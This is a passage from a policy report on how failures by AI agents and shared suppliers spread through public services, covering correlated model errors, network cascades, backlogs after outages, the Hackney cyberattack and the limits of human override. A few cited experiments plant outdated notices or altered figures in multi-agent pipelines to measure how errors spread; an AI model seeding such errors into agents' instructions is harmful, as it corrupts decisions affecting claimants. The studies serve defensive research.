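A supplier may also withdraw a model it has become worried about. Two events in 2026 raise this possibility. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended after its launch in June, and in September OpenAI announced that it would pause tool use by its most capable models, along with their training and evaluation. Press reports mostly treated OpenAI's decision as a pause in training, so it may have had little effect on customers. It is unclear whether either event interrupted a public service.

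Safety suspensions could still be harder to plan for than contract disputes. The Pentagon negotiated with Anthropic for months and then had a phase-out period, but a supplier that believes a model is dangerous has good reason to stop it at once. An agent also depends more on tools than a chatbot does. Without them, a model could still draft a letter about a permit but could not open the file or issue the permit.

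Both events concerned a supplier's newest or most capable models. An office could therefore reduce this risk by running its agents on an established model, or by keeping the previous one tested and ready. Running an open model on its own computers, as the UAE's FedAI can, would further protect the office from a withdrawal by the supplier, but not from one by its own government. The Pentagon had to remove the copies of Claude it was running, even though Anthropic had no way to switch them off.

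### Whether a second supplier solves the problem

A second supplier would have helped the Pentagon a great deal, because the ban applied to one company. The State Department could turn to OpenAI within days. But two suppliers may rent computers from the same cloud company, or the agents built on them may need the same login service, so one failure could affect both. Both would also have faced the same contract terms, because Hegseth had ordered in January 2026 that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". A second supplier with similar objections could have ended up in the same dispute.

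Even a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit of having two systems. Suppose each system is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and the office can work as long as one is running.

| Assumption | How often both are down | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
| The failures are independent | 1% × 1% = 0.01% | About 53 minutes |
| A tenth of each system's failures are shared | 0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.11% | About 9.5 hours |

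In the second row, a shared cause stops both systems 0.1% of the time. Each system is also down for another 0.9% of the time because of separate failures, which overlap only by chance. The two systems are therefore down together almost eleven times as often as the office would expect if it assumed their failures were independent.

By this calculation, money is better spent on reducing shared failures than separate ones. Halving the shared failures would cut the joint downtime from 9.5 hours to about 5.1, while halving the separate failures of both systems would cut it only to about 8.9. The share of one tenth is only an assumption, and an office would have to estimate its own by listing everything that both systems need.

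Wrong decisions can coincide too. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), where algorithmic monoculture means that many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. In their mathematical model, two employers hire from the same applicants, using either a shared ranking or their own assessments. Even if the shared ranking is more accurate than either employer's own judgement, they can end up with worse hires overall when both use it. The second employer then takes the next name on the list, whereas with a separate assessment that employer might have noticed a good applicant whom the ranking had placed too low.

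Models bought from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 language models, using two public collections of test results and a task in which models screened job applicants' CVs. In one of the collections, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, tended to have more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their companies and designs differed.

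The study used test questions and CVs, not benefit files, and it predates the strongest models of late 2026. Its 60% figure is how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, which would make the wrong answer look right. It is not how often the second model is wrong when the first is.

A public body might use two models to check each other, accepting a decision when they agree and sending it to an official when they differ. In an invented example, both models are wrong about the same 50 claims out of 1,000. If they choose among several benefit rates and pick the same wrong rate for 30 of these claims, those 30 errors are accepted and an official sees the other 20. If they can only approve or refuse each claim, all 50 errors are accepted, because each claim has only one possible wrong answer.

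## How the failures spread: a comparison

In each case so far, one fault reached many people or offices, but it did so by different routes.

| Route | Cases | What set the speed | What set the reach | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong rule applied to many people | Robodebt, MiDAS | How many letters or findings the software issued | Everyone whose records met the rule's conditions | A court case in Australia, the agency itself in Michigan |
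| A plan with no slack | Louisville | How late each run ended | Every school whose bus had served another school first | The district cancelled classes |
| Many units waiting for one human team | Waymo in San Francisco | How far requests outran answers | Every car that needed help, and the traffic behind it | Waymo suspended rides and cleared the cars, and power returned |
| Shared infrastructure | Daejeon, Microsoft 365, perhaps Wuhan | The emergency shutdown in Daejeon, rerouted traffic at Microsoft | Every system in the building or behind the gateway | Engineers repaired rooms and servers in batches |
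| Shared supplier | The US ban on Claude | The government's deadlines | Every agency or contractor that used Claude, even inside another product | Other models and, for civilian agencies, a court order |

When a rule is wrong, the number of wrong decisions is roughly the number of decisions per week, times the share that are wrong, times the weeks until someone halts the process. Robodebt sent about as many letters in a week as Centrelink's officers had reviewed files in a year. At the same error rate, officials would have to notice a mistake within a week to limit the wrong decisions to the number they once made in a year. An AI agent working at that pace would leave them equally little time.

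In Louisville, delays passed from school to school within a morning, but drivers started over the next day, so one day's delay did not add to the next. The San Francisco queue grew only when requests came in faster than they were answered, and its length was limited because waiting cars send no new requests. Microsoft's overload had no such limit, since every server that failed added to the load on the rest.

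Technical separation limited two of the failures before anyone reacted. The Daejeon fire did not reach the roughly 900 systems at the agency's other two sites, and DWP's payments probably continued because they did not need the public websites. Separation does not protect against a ban, which applies through contracts and orders. The ban covered even the copies of Claude that the Pentagon ran itself, but it was the only one of these failures to come with a notice period, at least for the Pentagon.

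Failures can spread by several routes in the same system. The UAE's FedAI, for example, uses shared agents, infrastructure and suppliers, and has a limited number of human specialists.

### Twenty services that must all work

An agent that issues permits may need a login service, a population register, a payment system, a network and a language model, among other things. If it needs all of them at once, engineers describe the services as being in series. When the services fail independently, the share of time that the whole chain works is the product of the separate shares. For 20 services, each available 99.9% of the time, that is:

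0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.980, or about 98%

Each service is down for about 8.8 hours a year, but the permit office is down for about 7.2 days, even though every supplier has met its target. For the whole chain to reach 99.9% availability, each service would need about 99.995%, or 26 minutes of downtime a year. Relying on fewer services may be cheaper. If the agent could issue permits with only ten of them, the office's downtime would fall to about 3.6 days a year.

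Failures that coincide are bad for an office with two suppliers, but they reduce total downtime in a chain of services. If all 20 services failed only at the same moments, the office would lose 8.8 hours a year instead of 7.2 days. This is one reason moving everything to a shared platform can improve average availability.

The same arithmetic applies to mistakes. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time and nothing corrects its errors, about 82% of its cases finish without an error.

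### Two networks that depend on each other

Multiplying availabilities leaves out the damage that one failure can do to other services. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) gives the example of power stations and the computer servers that control them. When a station fails, its servers lose power, other stations lose the control those servers provided, and more servers shut down. In the example, the failure of a single station eventually blacks out more than half of the system.

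Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, worked out how much damage two such networks can survive. The journal *Nature* published the work in 2010. In their model, each network consists of nodes joined by random links, and every node depends on exactly one partner in the other network. A failure then develops in steps:

1. Some nodes in network A fail at random, and their partners in network B fail with them.
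2. The losses break A into separate groups. Only the largest group keeps working, so every node outside it fails, along with its partner in B.
3. These new losses break up B, whose smaller groups fail and take their partners in A with them.
4. The failures pass back and forth until no more nodes drop out or nothing is left.

How much damage a network can withstand depends on its average number of links per node, *k*. A single random network keeps a large working group if more than 1/*k* of its nodes survive the initial failure. Two mutually dependent networks need more than 2.4554/*k* to survive. With four links per node, the single network breaks up after losing 75% of its nodes, and the pair after losing about 39%.

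According to the model's equations, if 40% of the nodes initially fail, just over the limit for the pair, 53% of the original nodes remain in A's largest group. In a single network, the failures would stop there and those nodes would keep working. In the pair, the working share falls to 43% after B breaks up, then to 39%, 36% and eventually zero.

The collapse is also sudden. At the limit, about 31% of the nodes still work, and a slightly larger initial loss leaves none working. A single network shrinks gradually, as *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains, so its operators have more warning.

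Buldyrev and colleagues also found that highly connected nodes, or hubs, lose their usual advantage when two networks depend on each other. Hubs hold a single network together when failures are random. But when networks are paired, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network, and it fails when that node is cut off. Similarly, a national register with excellent servers could depend on one small office that maintains its access list.

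Real governments do not meet the model's assumptions, and the differences push the result in both directions.

| Assumption in the model | What happens in a government | Effect on the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Each node depends on exactly one partner | Hundreds of offices may need one login service, while others have a second supplier | Larger or smaller |
| Failures and links are random | A fire or a bad update hits related systems together | Often larger |
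| Only the largest group keeps working | A cut-off office may continue with local records and paper | Smaller |
| Nobody repairs or bypasses anything during the failure | Engineers isolate faults and switch to spares | Smaller |
| The networks are extremely large | A government may have only hundreds or thousands of systems | The limit is less sharp |

The 39% figure therefore shows that mutual dependence can make a system much more fragile than either half looks alone, but it does not predict when a government would collapse. None of the cases shows a full cascade back and forth. Daejeon comes closest, because the fire there also took down the management system that officials needed to count what they had lost.

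*Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) cites a finding by Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin that two networks break up gradually rather than abruptly once the coupling between them is weak enough. A telephone line or a stored list of approved payments weakens the coupling because it lets an office keep working for a while after its partner fails.

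### When one agent's output becomes another's input

AI agents also depend on what other agents have written. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a false statement by a language model can lead to an incorrect call to a software tool and then affect later steps. In an invented example, four agents process a housing benefit claim. The first misreads a monthly income of £1,400 on a payslip as £4,100. The second calculates that the household earns too much, and the third writes a refusal. The fourth approves the letter because it matches the calculation. Every agent after the first has done its task correctly, and every server is running normally.

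Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, review the open problems of cascading failures in agentic AI. They distinguish failures that spread between agents from failures that spread between layers, such as hardware, system software, the model and the agent. They expect failures to spread up the layers more often than down, because an agent depends on everything beneath it. But an agent can also disrupt the layers below, for example by repeating a failed request until it overloads a login service. They recommend mapping the dependencies between layers, monitoring the layers together and placing checkpoints where one layer passes its output to the next. They argue from engineering experience and report no experiments of their own.

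Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured spread between agents in six frameworks, which are software packages for making several agents work together. They gave the starting agent a plausible but outdated notice about where to find data, then counted how many of the three or four agents repeated the notice or relied on it. The frameworks represent three ways of organising the work:

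- **In a chain**, each agent passes its work to the next. The error advanced step by step and reached every agent in MetaGPT, and 89% on average in LangChain.
- **In a star**, one coordinating agent directs the others. The error jumped to the whole group once the coordinator adopted it, and reached every agent in both LangGraph and CrewAI.
- **In a mesh**, all agents read a shared conversation. The error reached every agent in AutoGen and CAMEL, within about three messages.

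The error spread even though some of these groups included an agent whose job was to review the work. In the two star-shaped frameworks, the adoption rate depended heavily on which agent first received the notice. The rate was 100% when the researchers gave the notice to the coordinator, but only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when they gave it to an ordinary worker. An office with a limited budget for checking should therefore start with the agent that directs the others.

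These results probably overstate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because Xie and colleagues put the notice in the agent's standing instructions, which agents are built to follow. That resembles an office where someone forgot to update the official guidance. When the researchers put a plain false claim in an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final result, except in one combination of framework and task, where it did so in 47% of runs. They also report that, on average, a correction at the second step came after one round of contaminated work, and a correction at the sixth step came after 3.9 rounds. A later correction therefore has more contaminated work to address, but this doesn't show that the agents had become more resistant to correction.

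Later agents can also make an error harder to detect by changing its form. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) altered 346 figures in the output of the first of four agents that analysed company accounts. A separate model that audited the outputs without access to the correct figures flagged 72% of the errors in the first agent's output but only 51% in the last agent's. By then, the agents had turned a wrong cost into a growth rate and then into a sentence about the company's difficulties.

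Checking after every agent left 16% of the errors in the final reports, compared with 58% for a check only at the end and 61% for no check. Part of this gap arose because the checks between agents passed corrections on, while the final check could only detect errors. All the checks also had the correct figures to compare against. In the housing example, that would mean going back to the payslip, which the fourth agent never saw. The experiment used older models and only financial documents, so the percentages may not hold for a benefits office.

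Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found the opposite pattern in 500 runs with two or three agents. Later agents corrected or weakened 54.6% of the false claims the researchers tracked and made 7.3% of them worse. In the three-agent chains, the score for unsupported content fell from 0.42 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents also removed some true material, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

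Some of the improvement may come from the choice of models. The published averages imply that the third agent in the main runs was always LLaMA-3-70B, the model with the lowest score for unsupported content. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had a final score of about 0.33, still better than GPT-5.3's average score as the first agent.

The two experiments gave the agents different information and different tasks. In the study by Jamshidi and colleagues, each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, and the questions covered general subjects such as photosynthesis, which were already in the models' training data. In the chain built by Singh and Pawar, each agent received only the previous agent's text and turned it into something new. Processing a benefit claim is closer to the second arrangement. A claimant's income isn't in any model's training data, so a later agent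 can catch a misread payslip only if it receives the payslip.

An agent's mistakes may also cluster. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, analysed records of coding agents and found that knowing about recent errors improved predictions of the next ones. This evidence is early, since the test used only 52 errors in 78 sessions and the labels were provisional. If the pattern holds, more cases would be free of errors than the multiplication for 20 steps gives, but the faulty cases would tend to contain several errors each. An official who finds one mistake would then have good reason to check the rest of that agent's recent work.

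### When automation limits the spread

Automation can also make failures easier to contain. Software can log the facts and the version of the rule behind every decision, programmers can correct every copy of it at once, and engineers can roll a system back to its last working version. When people apply the rules themselves, a hundred officials may misunderstand a new rule in different ways, and managers would have to retrain them all and reread the files to find out who was affected.

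Robodebt provides the best evidence that a uniform error can be corrected quickly, since the government could cancel the debts based on averaged income as a group and refund most of the money within months. But the same uniformity had spread the error, and the ability to correct it quickly did not help during the years when ministers defended the scheme. Louisville's routes had no single fault, so staff had to fix missing stops and unsafe turns one at a time.

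Speed is another argument for automation. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, describe electricity and information technology as hubs from which failures spread to other services. They accept full automation for tasks such as balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, where people are too slow to prevent a cascade, as long as engineers have built in safeguards. They offer no measurements, but their point about reaction time is hard to dispute.

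Microsoft's outage shows the risk of fast automation, because automatic protections acted faster than people could and spread the overload. Fast automation contains a failure if it cuts off the faulty part, or if the remaining parts have enough spare capacity to take over its work.

Detecting an error also does little good unless something blocks it. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits agents' messages into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends contradictory ones back for correction. The strictest version kept planted errors out of the final result in 94% of runs on average. In a separate test, when the researchers kept detection but removed blocking and correction, the final result was free of the error in only 3% of runs, compared with 2% with no protection. The detection-only version also processed almost five times as much text as the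 unprotected system.

The argument for automation therefore depends on fairly demanding conditions. The log has to identify every affected case, and it has to survive the failure, unlike the files on South Korea's G-Drive. Engineers must be able to return quickly to a recent, tested version, which Microsoft's engineers could not do in November. If the office uses a language model, it also needs access to the old version, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

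The most important condition for rollback is that the decision itself can be reversed. A city can restore its previous traffic-signal timings in minutes, and most drivers won't notice. Restoring the previous version of benefits software stops new mistakes, but it doesn't return money that a debt collector has already taken from someone's account.

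## What decides how long recovery takes

Officials can halt a faulty program in a day but may still need years to repay the people it harmed. The table compares the four recovery times across the cases and adds a case, the 2020 cyberattack on Hackney Council in London. For stoppages, the stopping time runs until those in charge ended the immediate danger, such as a fire or cars stopped in the road.

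| Case | Detection | Stopping | Restoration | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 18 months | Nearly 3 years | Does not apply | More than 8 years, as expected |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Unknown | Unknown; ended about 2 years after launch | Does not apply | About 9 years until a court approved a settlement |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Unknown | Unknown; ended after about 14 years | Does not apply | Unfinished after 6 years |
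| Louisville buses | Hours, after warnings in July | Less than a day | 8 to 11 days; reliable service took longer | Unknown |
| Waymo, San Francisco | Under 3 hours | About 55 minutes to suspend rides, hours to clear the streets | Less than a day where power was back | Unknown |
| Apollo Go, Wuhan | Unknown, probably minutes | By the next day | About 4 months, in some districts only | Unknown |
| Daejeon fire | Probably minutes | About 22 hours | 95 days | Unknown; some files still missing |
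| Microsoft 365 | Probably minutes | Same as restoration | 23 hours 50 minutes | Unknown |
| DWP attack | Unknown | Same day | 6 days for Universal Credit, longer for others | Unknown |
| Hackney attack | Unknown | Unknown | Nearly 8 months; some services took until 2022 | Unknown overall |
| US ban on Claude | None, because the government announced it | Does not apply | About a week to more than 6 months | Does not apply |

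How long recovery takes depends more on how soon an error shows than on what kind of software made it. When a service stopped, people usually noticed within minutes or hours, and repairs took between a day and several months. In three cases, software kept producing wrong decisions for years, and in two of them redress took even longer than the failure itself. Louisville's bus plan was also wrong, but people noticed on the first day because children were standing at bus stops.

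An organisation can shut down its services soon after noticing an attack, even if the intruder went undetected for a long time. DWP took its services down at about 9 p.m. on the day it noticed the intruder, according to a Times journalist cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Welfare and Pension Services Taken Offline Following Cyber Incident*. The intruder may have been inside for an hour or for months by then.

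Recovery time depended mostly on what people had to do before the service could safely run again. Microsoft's servers were intact and needed a fix and two restarts. DWP had to confirm that the attacker was gone. Engineers in Daejeon had to clean or replace equipment, and Baidu needed both a repair and official permission.

None of these times is typical, and an average of them would be meaningless. The table includes only cases that were large, harmful or well documented, so it leaves out minor faults fixed within hours, such as login failures. It also leaves out wrong decisions that nobody has discovered yet, which could have the longest detection times of all. Centrelink had used income apportionment for almost three decades, and had already stopped, when the Ombudsman found it unlawful.

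### Why six days without a service can mean a month of delays

Restoring a service leaves the work that arrived while it was down. Each day of the outage adds that day's arrivals to the backlog, minus whatever staff manage to handle through the fallback:

backlog = (arrivals per day − fallback capacity per day) × days out

Once the service is back, staff still have to deal with each day's new arrivals. Only the capacity left over reduces the backlog:

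clearing time = backlog ÷ (capacity per day − arrivals per day)

In an invented example, a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a day. Its system fails for six days, during which staff process 1,500 claims a day by hand, leaving a backlog of (10,000 − 1,500) × 6 = 51,000 claims. Once the system returns, the office can process 12,000 claims a day, 2,000 more than it receives. Clearing the backlog therefore takes 51,000 ÷ 2,000 = 25.5 days, and the office is back to normal about a month after the failure began. If it processes claims in order of arrival, someone who applies on the day the system returns waits just over four days, and the wait then shrinks gradually.

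| Change | Backlog | Clearing time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51,000 | 25.5 days |
| Restore the system a day sooner | 42,500 | 21.3 days |
| Double the fallback to 3,000 a day | 42,000 | 21 days |
| Raise capacity afterwards to 14,000 a day | 51,000 | 12.8 days |

Raising capacity by a sixth halves the time needed to clear the backlog, because it doubles the spare capacity. An office that can process only 10,500 claims a day looks more efficient in an ordinary week, but it would need 102 days to clear the same backlog. Louisville's drivers had the same problem, a plan with no slack.

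An AI agent might do much better here, since software can often process far more cases than arrive. At 50,000 claims a day, it would clear the backlog in about 31 hours, provided that nothing else in the process is slower. But suppose the agent passes 2% of claims to specialists, who normally receive 200 a day and can handle 220. The backlog adds 1,020 cases to their queue, and with spare capacity for only 20 a day, they need 51 days to clear them.

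The formula also leaves out the work of entering claims handled by hand into the system later, which is usually necessary. If that takes a third of the work of a new claim, the 9,000 claims handled by hand add another day and a half. The formula also assumes that harm begins when the system stops, but a buffer can delay it. IBTimes UK's *DWP Promises Funds Will Be 'Paid as Normal' After Cyber Attack* reports that the minister, Pat McFadden, said the department clears payments several days in advance. With such a buffer, a short failure in preparing payments might not make any of them late.

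### Hackney: nearly eight months without computers

Hackney Council runs local services for part of east London. Attackers entered its systems in October 2020 through a dormant account and encrypted 440,000 files. They also deleted 10% of the council's backup before staff could intervene, according to an investigation by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2024). The ICO called the breach avoidable, though the council disputed that it had failed in its security duties. AI played no reported part in the attack, but an AI agent that assessed benefits would have lost the same records.

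A week later the council could not accept new claims for housing benefit or pay existing ones, according to Computer Weekly's *Hackney Council services to be disrupted ‘for some time’*. It could waive penalties for residents who couldn't pay their council rent or tax, but it couldn't make private landlords wait, so tenants who depended on housing benefit risked eviction. DWP's claimants fared better in 2026 because their regular payments continued.

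The most detailed account of how the backlog affected one person is *London Borough of Hackney (21 006 884)* (2022), a decision by the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates complaints against English councils. Mr B, who was self-employed, had been receiving housing benefit and a council tax reduction. The council suspended both while it waited for details of his income. By 15 September 2020 it had enough information to make a decision, but it still had not made one when the attack came on 11 October.

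The council then had no IT systems until the end of May 2021. Mr B asked about his claim in November and April, and sent a new form in June. The council reassessed his housing benefit in September 2021 and his council tax reduction in February 2022, more than eight months after the systems returned. The Ombudsman accepted that much of the delay was outside the council's control, but found a service failure that had caused Mr B financial hardship. The council agreed to pay him £200.

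In the invented office, each day of outage takes 4.25 days to clear. At that rate, an outage as long as Hackney's would take more than two and a half years to clear. Hackney's real rates must have differed, but Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall ‘still working to recover data’* reports that the council's revenues and benefits staff still had a backlog more than a year after the attack. Extra spending had a limited effect. BBC News' *Hackney Council still addressing 2020 cyber attack* reports that the council spent £344,000 on extra agency staff, partly to manage the backlog, and £413,000 on IT consultants. The council signed the contract for a new housing management system in December 2024, four years after the attack.

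The clearest figures concern requests for information, which British public bodies normally have to answer within 20 working days. ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (Section 48) Practice Recommendation* (2022) shows that Hackney received between 156 and 183 requests a month in the first half of 2022 and answered between 57% and 72% on time. Staff gave priority to the oldest requests, and between April and August they cut the number more than six months overdue or old from 157 to 63. The total overdue still rose from 177 to 185, because about a hundred newer requests had become overdue. The council had almost no spare capacity, so answering the oldest requests first made newer ones wait longer and did not shorten the queue.

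More staff would not have cleared all of it either. The council had put some requests on hold because the attack had made the information inaccessible. The housing director, Steve Waddington, also told a council meeting that benefits data was missing for "a high number of cases" processed between July and October 2020, according to the Hackney Gazette. When a file no longer exists, staff have to start the case again with the claimant, who may not have kept the papers.

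### When citizens' AI tools raise demand

The time needed to clear a backlog also depends on how much new work arrives, and the public's use of AI may be adding to that work. A chatbot can help someone find a benefit, write the claim and appeal against a refusal. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses the term "agentic flooding" for cases where AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a service. Its broad definition of an agent includes ordinary chatbots that can search the web.

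The search for examples covered 12 countries and 13 areas of government. Language models found and documented candidates, and a person checked them. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 met all three conditions: a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI. The 84 come from 11 jurisdictions. Officials made the attribution in 58 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26.

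In 87% of the cases, people used language models to generate text with little effort and then handled the rest of the process themselves. Agents that navigate government websites on their own were not yet evident. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blamed AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in court cases in 2025. Some of the letters were more than 4,000 pages long.

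The study makes a good case that AI is adding to the work of some offices. This is plausible because making requests easier has raised demand before. For example, an app for reporting problems to the city of Boston led to 33% more reports. Schmitz and colleagues also argue that for a rival explanation to hold, officials in many countries and services must have made the same mistake independently. That is a fair point, but the officials may not be so independent, because they read the same news about AI and a struggling office has reason to blame something outside its control.

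The study cannot show how much of any surge AI caused, and does not claim to. Only 25 of the cases have figures for demand over time, and in some of those demand was already rising before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The search kept only services where somebody had blamed AI, so it cannot show how common the problem is. It may also miss many cases, because a claim on a short online form looks much the same whether or not AI helped to complete it. A stronger test would compare services that accept long free text with similar services that do not, before and after 2022.

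Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, expects much more. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, he describes asking an agent whether his council tax was fair. It found that his house was in a higher tax band than his neighbours' and offered to take the matter further, at a cost of about 12p. He also notes that appeals against DWP's benefit decisions have risen by more than 60% since 2022, when the first AI tools for benefits appeared. The timing is weak evidence that the tools caused the rise, since appeals also increase when a department makes more decisions or refuses more people.

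The effects Schmitz and colleagues have found so far are moderate, but an office recovering from an outage has less room for extra work than in a normal month. The next table shows the same six-day outage with higher arrivals throughout. Capacity stays at 1,500 a day during the outage and 12,000 a day afterwards.

| Claims a day | Backlog after six days | Spare capacity afterwards | Clearing time |
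|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 51,000 | 2,000 | 25.5 days |
| 10,500 | 54,000 | 1,500 | 36 days |
| 11,000 | 57,000 | 1,000 | 57 days |
| 11,500 | 60,000 | 500 | 120 days |
| 12,000 | 63,000 | 0 | Never |

A 10% rise in claims more than doubles the time needed to clear the backlog. If arrivals stay at 10,000 but each claim takes 10% more work, clearing the backlog also takes 57 days, because staff process fewer claims both while working by hand and afterwards. This matters because 90% of the cases in the study involved more complex requests, while 60% involved a higher number of requests.

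Delay can also add to an office's work, because people write to ask about their claims. After the attack, Mr B contacted Hackney three times about his, and someone has to read every such message. A software agent that checks for progress every morning would send far more. An office can reduce the number of messages by publishing which claims it has reached, so that people and their software can check progress without contacting it.

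Fees and in-person appointments reduce new applications fastest, and governments had added an obstacle of this kind in 14 of the 84 cases. But these obstacles also deter people who are entitled to help, especially those who are poor or find computers difficult. The backlog shrinks partly because some of those people never apply.

### Finding 18,000 errors among 900,000 decisions

After a wrong-decision failure, the office has to go back over cases it thought it had finished. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day, gets 2% of them wrong, and officials notice after 90 days. By then it has made 900,000 decisions, of which 18,000 are wrong.

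If nothing distinguishes the wrong decisions from the others, staff must review all 900,000. At 3,000 a day, that takes 300 days, and it requires staff in addition to those who handle new claims. Each day that the error goes unnoticed adds 10,000 decisions and more than three days of review. If officials had noticed the error after nine days, the review would have taken 30 days.

Good records make recovery much faster. In the middle row of the table, the error occurred only with one type of payslip, which appeared in 5% of cases.

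| What the records reveal | Decisions to review | Time at 3,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that separates right from wrong | 900,000 | 300 days |
| Which cases contained that type of payslip | 45,000 | 15 days |
| Which decisions the error changed | 18,000 | 6 days |

They also make the review more accurate. If reviewers wrongly overturn 1% of the correct decisions they check, reviewing every case would create 8,820 new errors, almost half as many as the review was meant to correct. Reviewing only 45,000 cases would reduce that to 270.

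The office can narrow the search like this only if it has saved the documents, facts, instructions, rule or model version, and result for each decision. It cannot reconstruct most of this afterwards. By checking a random sample of 1,000 decisions, officials would quickly learn that about 2% were wrong, which is useful for planning, but they would identify only about 20 of the 18,000 people.

Rerunning the saved cases through a corrected system is less reliable with a language model than with a fixed rule. If the corrected model disagrees with the old decision in 5% of cases, staff again have 45,000 to review, but some of those disagreements will come from chance variation between runs. This review will also miss any case that both versions get wrong.

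After officials find the errors, they still have to pay the people affected. Robodebt's refunds were quick, but the first settlement, which the court approved in June 2021, needed more steps. Officials finished deciding who would receive a payment in October, according to Services Australia's *Implementation Plan for Settlement Distribution Scheme*, then notified the group members of their categories. An independent assurer and the victims' lawyers had to confirm each step before the next could begin. People received their money in September 2022, 15 months after the approval, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*.

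The second settlement also needed changes to the law so that compensation would not count as income and reduce people's benefits. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* explains that the government prioritised those amendments to avoid delaying payments. Some of the time redress takes therefore depends on courts, lawyers and legislators, and faster computers would not shorten that part.

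A government can avoid reviewing cases by paying everyone a standard amount. Australia is doing this for income apportionment, which may have affected 5.5 million debts. At the 3,000 reviews a day in the example above, recalculating them all would take five years. *Australian Government*, a guide from Tasmania's council of social service (TasCOSS), lists the payment as the full debt if it was below A$200, and otherwise A$200, A$400 or A$600 depending on the debt's size. People can claim for each eligible debt until 29 January 2027. Anyone who accepts gives up the right to take legal action over the use of income apportionment for that debt.

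## Whether human override works in practice

Officials can cut a failure short by overriding the system, either by rejecting a single decision or by halting everything it does. Suppose a city's AI agent suspends housing benefit for hundreds of tenants because their landlord changed its company name, which the agent treats as a change of address. For an override to work, five conditions have to hold:

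1. **Someone notices.** An official sees that suspensions have tripled since Monday.
2. **She understands the problem.** She opens several files and finds that none of these tenants has moved.
3. **She has authority.** Her post allows her to halt the suspensions, or she can quickly reach a manager who may.
4. **She has time.** She can act before rents fall due on Friday.
5. **She has a means of acting that does not depend on the failed system.** She can cut off the agent's access to payments even if its control screen has frozen.

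Meeting four of the five conditions is not enough for human override to work. Louisville's coordinators understood in July that the bus routes were bad but had no authority to postpone them, Waymo's remote workers in San Francisco could not answer requests as fast as they arrived, and officials in Daejeon lost their management system along with the systems it tracked. Even meeting all five does not guarantee that override will work if the people with authority would rather defend the system.

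### What experiments show about wrong advice

People who check a computer's advice can make two opposite mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a computer's advice even when it is right.

Many laws and guidelines assume that officials will avoid both. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including proposed and enacted laws, official guidance and manuals for risk-scoring tools. He found three approaches and objected to each.

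| What the policy does | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | A token human signature gets round it |
| Stresses that officials keep their discretion | 14 | People often override good advice and follow bad advice |
| Requires "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No document defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients help little |

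Studies show that people reviewing an algorithm's output can trust it too much or too little. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised the number held in jail. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

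Green also argues that human oversight shifts blame onto junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green wants agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions.

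Green's argument is strongest for predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, because the reviewer cannot look up the answer. Checking whether an agent misread a payslip is easier, if the official can see the payslip. Green also limits "human oversight" to judgement at the moment of a particular decision, so his evidence leaves open whether managers can recognise a pattern of errors and shut a system down.

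Other experiments found less deference than he would lead one to expect. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some participants were told the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias in this experiment or a second one. But in the second, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. Because the comparison tests only whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts, it does not rule out that they defer too much to both.

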